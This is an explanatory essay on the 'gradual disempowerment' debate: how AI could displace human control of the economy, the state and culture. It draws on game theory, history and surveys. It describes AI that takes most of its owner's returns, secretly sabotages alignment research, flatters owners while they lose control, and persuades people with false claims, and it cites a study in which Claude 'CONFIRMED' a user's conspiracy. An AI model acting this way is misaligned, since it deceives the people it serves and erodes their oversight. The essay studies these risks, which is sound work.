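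Davidson thinks that even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to subsistence, which for an AI is the cost of running it. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $5. Making more copies is then profitable, and the growing supply pushes the wage down towards $1. Each copy would spend nearly all its pay on computing power and save almost nothing. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

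Davidson also argues that competition does not require AI to own anything. Competition might force the battery family to stop supervising its AI, but the family could tell the AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still compete and keep the profits. He therefore expects wealth to become very concentrated among humans. For similar reasons, he doubts that the most powerful people would let AI push them aside.

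Ordinary investors illustrate his point. A woman with a pension fund controls none of the companies in it, yet she receives an income from them and spends it as she likes. Losing control of a company matters much less if the owner still receives its profits and can buy what they want with them. But accountants, journalists and rival investors protect her, because they might notice if managers kept the money for themselves. The battery family might have to rely on AI for all of these checks.

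Davidson accepts that his argument weakens if AI systems do not represent their owners well. Competition could then lead owners to choose systems that serve them badly. Suppose one AI earns 5% a year on the family's capital and passes all of it on. Another earns 50%, uses 40 percentage points for its own purposes and passes on 10. A well-informed family might choose the second because it doubles their income, even though 80% of the return goes to things they do not want. In Davidson's extreme version, the AI passes on less than 1%. He considers this possible but doubts that it would last, since people could set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more faithful to its users.

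Jan Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that both private fortunes and taxes on AI would depend more on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. Another commenter answered that losing property would matter more once people could no longer support themselves with wages.

People could also lose property legally. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are bigger than they need. Suppose a family pays a 1% annual tax on land worth $1 million. If machines could use the land so productively that its value rose to $100 million, the tax would rise from $10,000 to $1 million a year. The family might have to sell the land, though the sale would make them rich.

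One commenter objected that AI income might be hard to tax, because an AI's own consumption could be difficult to distinguish from business spending. For example, the battery company's AI might buy far more computing power than the factory needs. The accounts would show an investment, the government would find no wage to tax, and the family would receive a smaller dividend. Davidson noted that the problem could arise even if AI systems earned nothing. The commenter also doubted that AI wages would fall to subsistence, because some companies earn more than their costs even in competitive markets and use the surplus to grow. Davidson agreed that wages would probably stay a little above that level.

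Kulveit also questioned whether collecting income in someone's name gives that person any control over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the Middle Ages, its predecessors collected customs duties that the king helped to set and could spend. Today the king has almost no say in what the agency collects or where the money goes.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose this power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. The objection weakens the comparison as a model of gradual change, but the comparison is still a fair example of the difference between formal and effective control. The objection also raises the question of why owners would give way if nobody threatened them.

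Duvenaud admits he has no decisive account of how people would stop receiving even a small share of the machine economy's income. Davidson's objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that AI would take all the income by default, but it is less convincing about who would direct the economy.

### How AI could come to hold property

AI systems cannot own property under current law in the United States or Britain. A legislature could change that by making them legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own name. Companies already have this status. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the European Commission did not propose a law to create it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood.

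Duvenaud doubts that such bans would last forever. He thinks it would be unstable for the most productive and persuasive members of a society to have no rights. People might campaign for AI systems they had come to care about, and the systems might campaign too. Davidson sees how sympathy could lead people to give property to AI, but not why economic competition would. He would want a human to be the final owner of any company an AI ran, unless there was strong evidence that the AI was well aligned.

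A company without human members could give AI much of the same power without making it a legal person. An ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, must have human directors, and a British company needs at least one. American limited liability companies have more flexible rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set one up, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. The program would then control a company that could own property. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and it is unclear whether founders can override this rule in the agreement.

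Existing law already lets AI systems spend money on an owner's behalf. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to make contracts that bind the owner even if no person has reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

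Davidson's point about competition gives owners little reason to think they will keep control. A company gains nothing by giving its AI legal title to a factory, but it may gain a lot by letting the AI spend money without waiting for approval. Suppose the battery family lets its AI spend up to $50 million a year, and the AI signs ten-year contracts for computing power and lithium. The family can cancel the AI's authority at any time, but the contracts will still bind the company. If the factory can't run without the AI, the family may also have to restore the AI's authority.

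Liability gives owners a reason to be careful, because they pay for the harm their AI causes. Liability works best when a mistake can ruin the person who allowed it. But shareholders in a limited company can usually lose only what they invested, and insurance can reduce the loss further. An owner with stakes in a hundred AI-run companies might therefore accept that a few will fail and supervise none of them closely.

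## Would the most powerful people let AI displace them?

Presidents and the heads of AI companies have the most to lose from being displaced by AI, and the most power to prevent it. They would probably prevent it if they saw it coming, could trust each other to hold back, and had AI that still obeyed them. Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect all three conditions to be met once developers have solved alignment. Its defenders reply that AI might serve institutions instead of the people who head them, and that rivals can fail to keep an agreement even when they all see the danger.

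### Davidson's challenge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence without anyone planning it, but he questions how the same could happen to the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies. If alignment were solved, each of them could ask a truthful, superintelligent AI adviser where current policies were leading. They would also be few enough to negotiate, and each would have a reason to keep promises because they would deal with each other year after year.

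Davidson also doubts that competition would force these people to give up control permanently. In his worst case, they shelter in bunkers, or have their minds copied onto computers, while their AI systems fight a fierce economic or military contest. Afterwards, they take charge of whatever their AI systems have won. The contest might be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in control at the end.

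He therefore expects either plain misalignment or power concentration. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a similar dilemma. An AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity might take over if misaligned, and if aligned, it might give the people who control it more power than any existing technology could. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Davidson worries more about such coups than about gradual change.

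He does think that everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He would also leave most of the work on this risk until later, because it would develop gradually, giving people time to study it with help from AI systems.

A reader made a similar case in a comment when Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on LessWrong, an online forum. The reader expected three protections to last. Developers who wanted to could stop AI from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements. No powerful society would give AI strong property rights before it was confident the AI was aligned. And no country would start a war that could destroy humanity. With these protections, the reader argued, owners and politicians would see what their AI was doing and could change it. In the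 reader's example, if everyone were starving while machines built gold statues to AI gods, a politician could win an election by promising to stop the construction.

The reader was not certain these protections would hold, and saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them. But losing any of the three protections would itself be a catastrophe, so the reader thought it might be better to work on the protections directly.

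One of the paper's co-authors replied that AI could make most decisions without having any legal rights, and that companies can do great harm without lying. A chief executive who finds her company doing harm to keep up with its rivals can close a department, but she cannot make the rivals stop. The reader was not persuaded and asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, in which no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician ends up with the power.

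David Duvenaud is much more pessimistic. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people aren't literally dead. They might, for example, survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He would also count it as doom if his family and most of humanity died and more competitive beings replaced them, even fairly interesting ones.

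Duvenaud's estimate conflicts less with Davidson's than it seems to, because it covers every route to such a world. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. Davidson would mostly count that as misalignment or a coup. The estimate also depends heavily on Duvenaud's values. If he thought a future of flourishing, competing beings was good, he would put the chance of doom at only 5–10%.

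### Whom would the AI serve?

In a reply under Davidson's post, Kulveit distinguishes two senses of "aligned". In the modest sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. In the much more demanding sense, it carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Kulveit agrees that the second kind of AI would prevent gradual disempowerment, but doesn't think the first kind would. Davidson answers that even the first kind would make him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

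They also disagree about who controls a government. Davidson thinks a few dozen people are in charge, while Kulveit thinks the person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. He expects a government's AI to be loyal either to the institution or to a particular person, such as the president. In the first case, officials end up approving decisions they have no real power over. In the second, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

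Suppose a president orders the government's AI to cancel a programme. The AI checks the order against statutes, court rulings and budget rules, and replies that the programme has to continue. Each refusal might be legally correct, and the next president would get the same answers. These refusals would protect the public from a would-be dictator, but they could also leave elected leaders with less control in practice.

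Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also pointed out that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. His first question is hard to answer if one person can change the AI's instructions. It is easier to answer if a president, a legislature and a court that distrust each other must all agree to the change, because the AI would keep its old instructions whenever they disagreed.

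In an essay on "shell games" and "flinches", Kulveit accuses optimists of moving the hard part of the problem from one system to another. They say the state will tax and regulate an automated economy so that people keep their influence, but when asked what would keep the state responsive, they point to the economy or to culture. Each answer relies on a system that AI would also be changing. He adds that people who understand the problem tend to flinch from thinking about it, which may be true but isn't evidence that their views are wrong.

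Truthful advisers would help only leaders who listened to them. One commenter on Davidson's post asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. An AI adviser might also tell a minister that the only way to keep humans in control was to rebuild the government completely, and then decline to help with anything that could destabilise the government.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and allow the public only restricted versions. This is a good reason to expect citizens to lose power, but it supports Davidson's view of the elite, since the people at the top would have the fully obedient AI.

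### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce each other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages. Its budget now depends on those companies, so it hesitates to restrict them. The companies use their profits to lobby for weaker rules and to fund AI-made entertainment and news, which gets people used to AI making decisions. Voters then object less when the government automates another ministry.

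A co-author complained that Davidson had examined the economy by itself and missed this. The co-author worried most that the idea of giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, would win the argument, rather than that people would fail to get a basic income. Kulveit added that people can use ideas to influence powerful people who have far more money than they do. He believes, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems that produced culture.

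Davidson also asked why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't reinforce each other in people's favour, since all three start out serving people fairly well. A simple model shows how an initial loss of human influence could either grow or fade. Suppose 80% of the loss in each system remains after a year, and each system also loses 15% of the other two's combined loss every year. If the economy alone starts with a loss of 9 points, each system has lost nearly 8 points after ten years. If the 15% is reduced to 5%, each has lost about 1 point after ten years, and the losses are fading.

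The total loss stays constant when the spillover is 10% (0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1), grows above that level and shrinks below it. Gains would spread in the same way, so a reform that gave people more influence over the state could also help them in the economy. Mutual reinforcement therefore makes the first changes more important but does not determine their direction. Predicting a decline also requires a reason to expect the first changes to go against people, and Kulveit and colleagues' reason is that machines will no longer need human labour.

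*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that several parties can lose control at the same time without another group gaining it. It cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one supplier's models could therefore disrupt thousands of businesses at once, and the supplier's owners might understand the fault no better than its customers did. Everyone could then lose control for a while, but the loss would be permanent only if no human group managed to repair or replace the systems.

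### Could leaders keep an agreement?

Davidson thinks the leaders would be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best in any one round by cheating but both do better over time by cooperating. Suppose two leaders promise to keep people in charge of their armies and largest companies. Each gets a payoff of R = 3 for every year that both keep the promise. A leader who secretly breaks it gets T = 5 for a year. The other side then finds out, and both race from that point on, getting P = 1 each per year.

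Let δ be the weight a leader puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the promise is worth R/(1−δ), and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation holds when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, which most leaders would easily meet. If cheating brings in 20 instead of 5, the threshold is 17/19, or about 0.89.

The weight δ depends on job security as well as patience. A president who values next year 95% as much as this year, but has only an 80% chance of still being in office, has a δ of 0.76. That is enough when T is 5 but not when it is 20. An equally patient dictator with a 98% chance of staying in power has a δ of 0.93, which is enough in both cases. Entrenched rulers might therefore find it easier to keep this kind of agreement than elected ones, unless the elected ones care what happens after they leave.

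The formula assumes that the cheated side can retaliate. With AI, a year's lead might be enough to win permanently, for example if the leading side's systems improved themselves or disabled the rival's weapons. Suppose that cheating has some chance of producing a permanent lead worth 10 a year and otherwise starts the usual race. The table shows how much weight leaders would then have to put on the future.

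| Chance that cheating wins permanently | Threshold if T = 5 | Threshold if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 25% | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

Once the chance is above about 22%, a leader who cheats can expect more than 3 a year afterwards, and so does better by cheating however much they care about the future. A patient leader also has more to gain from winning forever. Each side knows this about the other, and fear of becoming the permanent loser could push both to try to cheat first.

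Retaliation could restore cooperation. If a failed attempt led to a war in which the cheater lost 5 a year, a 25% chance of winning would no longer be tempting, and with T at 5 the threshold would fall to 0.32. Nuclear weapons might make such a threat believable today, but only as long as the rival's AI could not disable them.

Cheating would also have to be visible. If it took three years to detect, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.79 when T is 5, and from 0.89 to 0.96 when T is 20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversary keep humans in control of military systems. But an inspector would struggle to tell an officer who makes decisions from one who approves whatever the computer recommends.

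AI might help with inspection, but Davidson describes a problem with trusting the inspector. To check that another country's AI will keep a promise, an AI inspector might need to see all of that AI's code and training data. The other country would refuse because it could not be sure that the inspector would keep them secret. It would want to examine the inspector first, and the inspector's owner would object for the same reason.

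In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud discussed the more hopeful possibility that countries could jointly build an AI to enforce their agreements and all inspect it beforehand. He expects that as AI improves, people will get better at coordinating but lose influence. The outcome would then depend on whether they reached an agreement while they still had enough influence to shape it. This weakens Davidson's case for leaving the problem until later, because people might understand it best when they are least able to act on it.

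Leaders could also fail to agree on terms. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* noted that there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the benefits of cooperation. If everyone paused today, the leading country would keep its lead, but it would lose that lead if the pause began only after the others had caught up. An agreement is also harder to keep when it involves more leaders. If each independently has a 97% chance of keeping it, there is a 94% chance that two leaders both will, but only a 48% chance that 24 leaders all will. The agreement could survive some small violations, but perhaps not one by a leading AI company.

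Duvenaud compares the situation to the approach of a world war. Everyone can see such a war coming, and efforts to prevent it can make it more likely. But wars usually have winners, and so would a failed agreement on AI. If the winner's AI were aligned with the winner, power would become concentrated in the winner. AI would displace the winner only if the race also left the winner with AI that no human could direct.

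The same co-author thinks some leaders might accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year gives anything a century away about 0.6% of the weight they give the present (0.95^100). If enough people took such deals, others would have to do the same or fall behind. Davidson objected that a leader with truly aligned AI would not need to make this trade, because he could hand over the work and the AI would still represent his interests. The co-author replied that the best-performing AI might not be the best aligned.

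### AI that is only partly aligned

An AI could serve people badly without wanting to rule them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that people won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something, even if it would help them achieve many goals. Money is useful for almost everything, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Similarly, a misaligned AI might care about getting good ratings from its users but have no interest in disempowering humanity. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other dangers if AI is moderately misaligned but does not seek power.

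He doubts that such a situation would last. People could have millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans, work on alignment for years. If those systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they would build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they made none, one explanation would be that they were secretly sabotaging the work, which would mean they were seeking power after all.

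The other explanation is that the AI systems produce research that earns approval without solving the problem. Such systems would not conspire to hide this or stop people from improving their checks, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice. Their attempts to fix the problem might then produce either well-aligned AI or AI that seeks power.

But partial misalignment could last if new faults kept appearing. Suppose research cuts an AI's rate of bad decisions by 30% each year, while new abilities and more complicated work add 5 bad decisions per thousand. The rate would settle at about 17 per thousand (5/0.3). Even if research cut it by 90% a year, the rate would still be nearly 6 per thousand. Davidson acknowledges that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, and that companies might spend a shrinking share of their effort on alignment.

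To test his view, Davidson wrote the most convincing story of total displacement he could. The story includes about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt the models for customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Truthful AI makes companies look bad, so they stop offering it on certain subjects. People who warn that humans are losing control seem to be attacking everyone else, and changes in values make losing control look acceptable.

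In this story, hundreds of executives, owners and officials would have to cooperate, instead of the few dozen in Davidson's original challenge. Some refuse to make any deal with people they consider evil, even one that would benefit both sides. They also have less to fear than one might expect, because nobody is going to kill them. They lose the chance to use the universe's resources for anything that humans value, but many of them barely think about that.

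Davidson found the story coherent but unlikely. Radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies, but these people might live a very long time. He also expects power to be more concentrated than in the story, which would make agreement easier.

He then looked for a plausible version of the story in which alignment was solved. Companies would know how to build truthful AI but would sell flattering AI because customers liked it. To avoid admitting this, they would deceive themselves, until even their owners had no truthful AI to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he didn't consider it a large threat. AI has to be accurate wherever people can check its answers, and this might make it truthful elsewhere. Employees would also want a truthful version, which companies could keep for internal use.

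This version nearly settles the disagreement between the two sides. AI that flatters an owner while he loses his company is misaligned in any ordinary sense, even if its developer could have built something better. The co-author who debated Davidson similarly argued that if well-aligned AI performs much worse, competition could prevent people from using it. Displacing the whole elite therefore seems to require widespread use of misaligned AI, but that could happen even if people know how to build better-aligned AI.

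*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even aligned AI systems could lose influence to systems that put power first, unless they do the same. An owner could respond by telling an aligned AI to gain as much power as possible for him, so this mostly endangers people who also care about other things.

The economic part of the argument also matters if AI turns out to be misaligned. One commenter on Davidson's post noted that people can survive serious misalignment as long as the economy depends on them. If AI ended that dependence first, moderate misalignment could do far more damage.

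### Rulers in name only

Many rulers have lost effective control to people who worked for them. In the seventh and eighth centuries, the Merovingian kings of the Franks, whose kingdom included much of present-day France and western Germany, lost power to an official called the mayor of the palace. The mayor ran the royal household and came to command the army. When a king died in 737, the mayor, Charles Martel, left the throne empty and went on governing. His son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian king in 751 with the pope's support and took the throne.

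Einhard wrote that the last Merovingian kings gave ambassadors answers that other people had taught them. He was a courtier of the dynasty that replaced them, so he had a reason to make them look useless. His description would also fit a president who reads out what an AI has written.

Japan's emperors survived much longer in this position. Military rulers called shoguns held most of the power for much of the period from 1192 to 1868, although the emperor still formally appointed them. In the thirteenth century, the shoguns themselves became figureheads for a family of regents. The emperor's formal authority mattered again in 1868, when opponents of the last shogun overthrew his government in the emperor's name, but most of the power went to the politicians who had led the revolt.

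A nominal ruler can be useful to the people who hold the real power. One commenter on Davidson's post argued that medieval kings lasted because the royal court gave rival lords a place to settle disputes without much bloodshed, even though the lords could remove a king they disliked. Human owners and presidents might similarly keep their titles as long as their signatures helped AI-run organisations deal with each other. That protection can end quickly, as it did when Pippin decided to take the crown.

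These examples are more direct evidence for replacement than for displacement by AI. The mayors and shoguns were ambitious people with armed followers, so they resemble AI that seeks power more than AI that is merely unreliable. Several of the late Merovingians also became kings as children, and none had an adviser as capable as the ones Davidson imagines.

But a ruler could know about the problem and still fail to solve it. The retired emperor Go-Toba knew that the shogun's government had taken the court's power, and in 1221 he called on warriors to overthrow it. Most of them fought for the other side, and he spent the rest of his life in exile. A president who didn't act on an adviser's warning until the army was automated could also find that he had nobody left to command.

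## When would people stop caring who holds power?

People would stop caring who holds power if they expected their lives to be much the same whoever held it, or if they thought nothing they did could change it. AI could bring this about in six ways. It could make people comfortable under any ruler, gain control without a noticeable event, or seem to make better decisions than politicians. People could also come to rely on AI for company and information, adopt values that favour AI rule or give no weight to the distant future, or conclude that resistance is useless. There is some evidence for each of these, but little sign so far that people have become indifferent.

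People care about power, in this sense, if they are willing to give something up to affect who has it, such as an evening, a day's pay or their safety. Someone who would march if the police stayed at home still cares, but is afraid. Fearful people and indifferent people look the same to a ruler until protesting becomes less dangerous.

### Comfort that does not depend on who rules

Elections matter to many families because the result affects their income. Suppose a family lives on $50,000 a year and would get another $3,000, or 6%, if one party won. If AI made the country so rich that the family received $200,000 whichever party won, an extra $3,000 from that party would add only 1.5%, and the family might not bother to vote.

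Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept the Senate and the elected offices of the Republic while taking control of both. The historian Tacitus wrote that he won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everyone with the pleasures of peace. But Tacitus added that the boldest opponents had already died in battle or by execution, so comfort only partly explains why Romans accepted his rule.

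Unconditional income does not seem to make people withdraw from politics. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen compared the recipients' voting records with those of other unemployed people and found that the payments raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points. Most recipients had already been getting a similar amount in benefits, so turnout more likely rose because they no longer had to meet the usual conditions than because they had more money.

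An American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. Broockman and colleagues found that the larger payments had little effect on political participation. In North Carolina, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians has shared casino profits among its members since the 1990s. Akee and colleagues found that the money did not change how often parents voted, but that children from the poorer families voted more as adults.

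These results are evidence against the idea that free money makes people passive. They are weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because the payments were modest and the recipients lived in states that still needed workers and taxpayers. The oil states are a closer match because they depend less on workers and taxpayers, but their governments often repress people as well as paying them.

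Comfortable people would still care who holds power if they believed a ruler might take their comfort away. People also argue about religion, war, immigration and status, and a larger income doesn't settle these disagreements. People who no longer worried about rent might have more time for them. In many democracies, richer people already vote at higher rates than poorer people.

### Change without a visible event

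Protest movements often form around an event, such as a cancelled election or a killing by the police. Gradual disempowerment might not include such an event. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jay Chooi, whose company tracks progress in robotics, says that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do."

Suppose a government hands 2% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year. After 34 years, people would make only half the decisions they once did (0.98^34 ≈ 0.50), though no year would have looked very different from the one before. Young officials would not remember the older arrangement. Tacitus noted that when Augustus died, more than forty years after winning the last civil war, few Romans were left who had seen the Republic.

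However, people sometimes notice gradual change. Climate change, for example, has led to very large protests, often after a heatwave or a scientific report. Emissions still rose for decades, so noticing a slow change may not be enough to stop it.

A slow transfer of power to AI would probably still include some sudden events. A company might dismiss 10,000 people in one morning, or an automated benefits office might cut off a whole city by mistake. People would then have a date to point to and someone to blame, even if most of the transfer had happened years earlier.

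### Believing that AI decides better than politicians

Some people might want AI to have more power because they think it would govern better. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, asks people around the world about this in a regular survey called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 36.6% of the 1,103 participants, who came from 69 countries, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives a figure of 38%, and its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the answers as consistent over three rounds between March and August 2025. The belief is common, but there is little sign that it is spreading.

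An older European survey gives a lower figure. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter preferred AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. The two results do not show that support has risen, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. It is easier to agree that AI could make better decisions than to say one wants it to make them.

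More people trust AI than support AI government. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and that only family doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots. Many people therefore trust a chatbot more than a politician without thinking it would make better decisions for them. A low opinion of politicians may explain much of the gap between trust in AI and support for AI government.

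More people distrust AI companies (36.9%) than distrust chatbots (15.5%), according to Agnew, CIP's research director. If a scandal showed that a company had been choosing its chatbot's political answers, some of the distrust of the company might spread to the chatbot.

Participants in the ninth round also strongly preferred AI that helped them understand an issue and reach their own decision, which suggests that most people want to use AI in politics without giving up their own judgement. Accuracy is another obstacle. A July 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG found growing optimism about AI, but 30% of people were concerned about the accuracy of its decisions. More accurate AI could remove that obstacle, at least on questions where people can check the answer.

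### Relying on AI for company and information

About two-thirds of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month, according to CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Someone whose closest confidant is an AI system might take a proposal to restrict AI as a threat to a friend. If the same system summarised the news, that person might learn of the proposal only through its summaries.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people already give up their judgement to chatbots. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's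 on a four-level scale.

They rated each conversation for three risks. A chatbot could distort someone's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or make personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic partner and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. Others asked whether a conspiracy against them was real, and Claude answered "CONFIRMED".

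Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

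The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

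Users often invited this by asking for verdicts and scripts, and they seldom argued with the answers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different kinds of users may have started to leave ratings.

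The study is good evidence that some people like to defer to AI, and that a company could lose users by discouraging this. But it is weak evidence about politics, because someone who lets Claude write their love letters may still have firm views about the president.

There is stronger evidence that AI can change political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further opinions moved after these conversations than after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

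| Who did the persuading | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still won.

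The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

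AI also persuaded people to give money. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later. Among people who replied when the researchers contacted them again, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to make anyone indifferent to who holds power for long.

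But people talk to chatbots often. If the effect fades at a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months means losing about 17% each month. If someone had one conversation a month and each moved them by only 2 points, the total effect would level off at about 12 points (2/0.17), nearly the initial effect of one very persuasive conversation. Nobody has tested this, and later conversations might have less effect than earlier ones.

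Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give power to the suppliers of AI even if everyone had equal access to it, because suppliers can decide which positions their systems argue for. This influence would be weaker if suppliers competed, or if people refused to discuss politics with an AI for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the study. Labels might not help much, since earlier research found that telling people a message came from AI did not make it less persuasive.

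### How harmful ideas could outlive their human hosts

AI could also change which ideas survive. Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between beliefs, customs and stories that spread from person to person. An idea that helps people, such as a good way to store grain, tends to spread because the people who hold it do well. Harmful ideas can also spread, by exploiting fear or by force. But an idea that ruins the people who believe it eventually runs out of believers, or their community loses to a healthier one.

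The Shakers, a Christian sect, show how this limit works. They believed in celibacy, so they could gain members only by recruiting outsiders or adopting children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

Suppose each generation of believers persuades only enough people to replace 80% of itself. A group of 1,000 would shrink to about 330 after five generations. Now suppose machines also spread the belief and convert 200 people each generation, regardless of the group's size. The group would stay at 1,000, because the converts would replace the 200 believers it would otherwise lose each generation. The belief would be just as bad for the people who held it, but it would no longer depend on them to spread it.

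Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken the old limit in other ways. AI systems could test thousands of versions of a message to find the one that best exploits a human weakness, and people would have less time to learn to resist it. AI systems would also pass ideas to each other, which would favour ideas that machines can easily process and repeat. In a mild outcome, human culture would be in a position like that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art than ever but have little influence on the countries around them. In the worst case, people would be used as a resource in ideological battles they could not follow.

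A pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through human culture. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories about Sydney. People could then bring the character back in other companies' models with a few lines of instructions, though Sydney did little damage.

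Davidson doubts that a culture harmful to humans would last, because people have the money and would prefer AI systems that were good for them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people prefer. Smoking is an example of both effects. People buy cigarettes and then pay for help to stop, and public campaigns against smoking eventually succeeded in many countries. But those campaigns depended on doctors and journalists whom the tobacco companies did not control.

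### Values that favour AI rule

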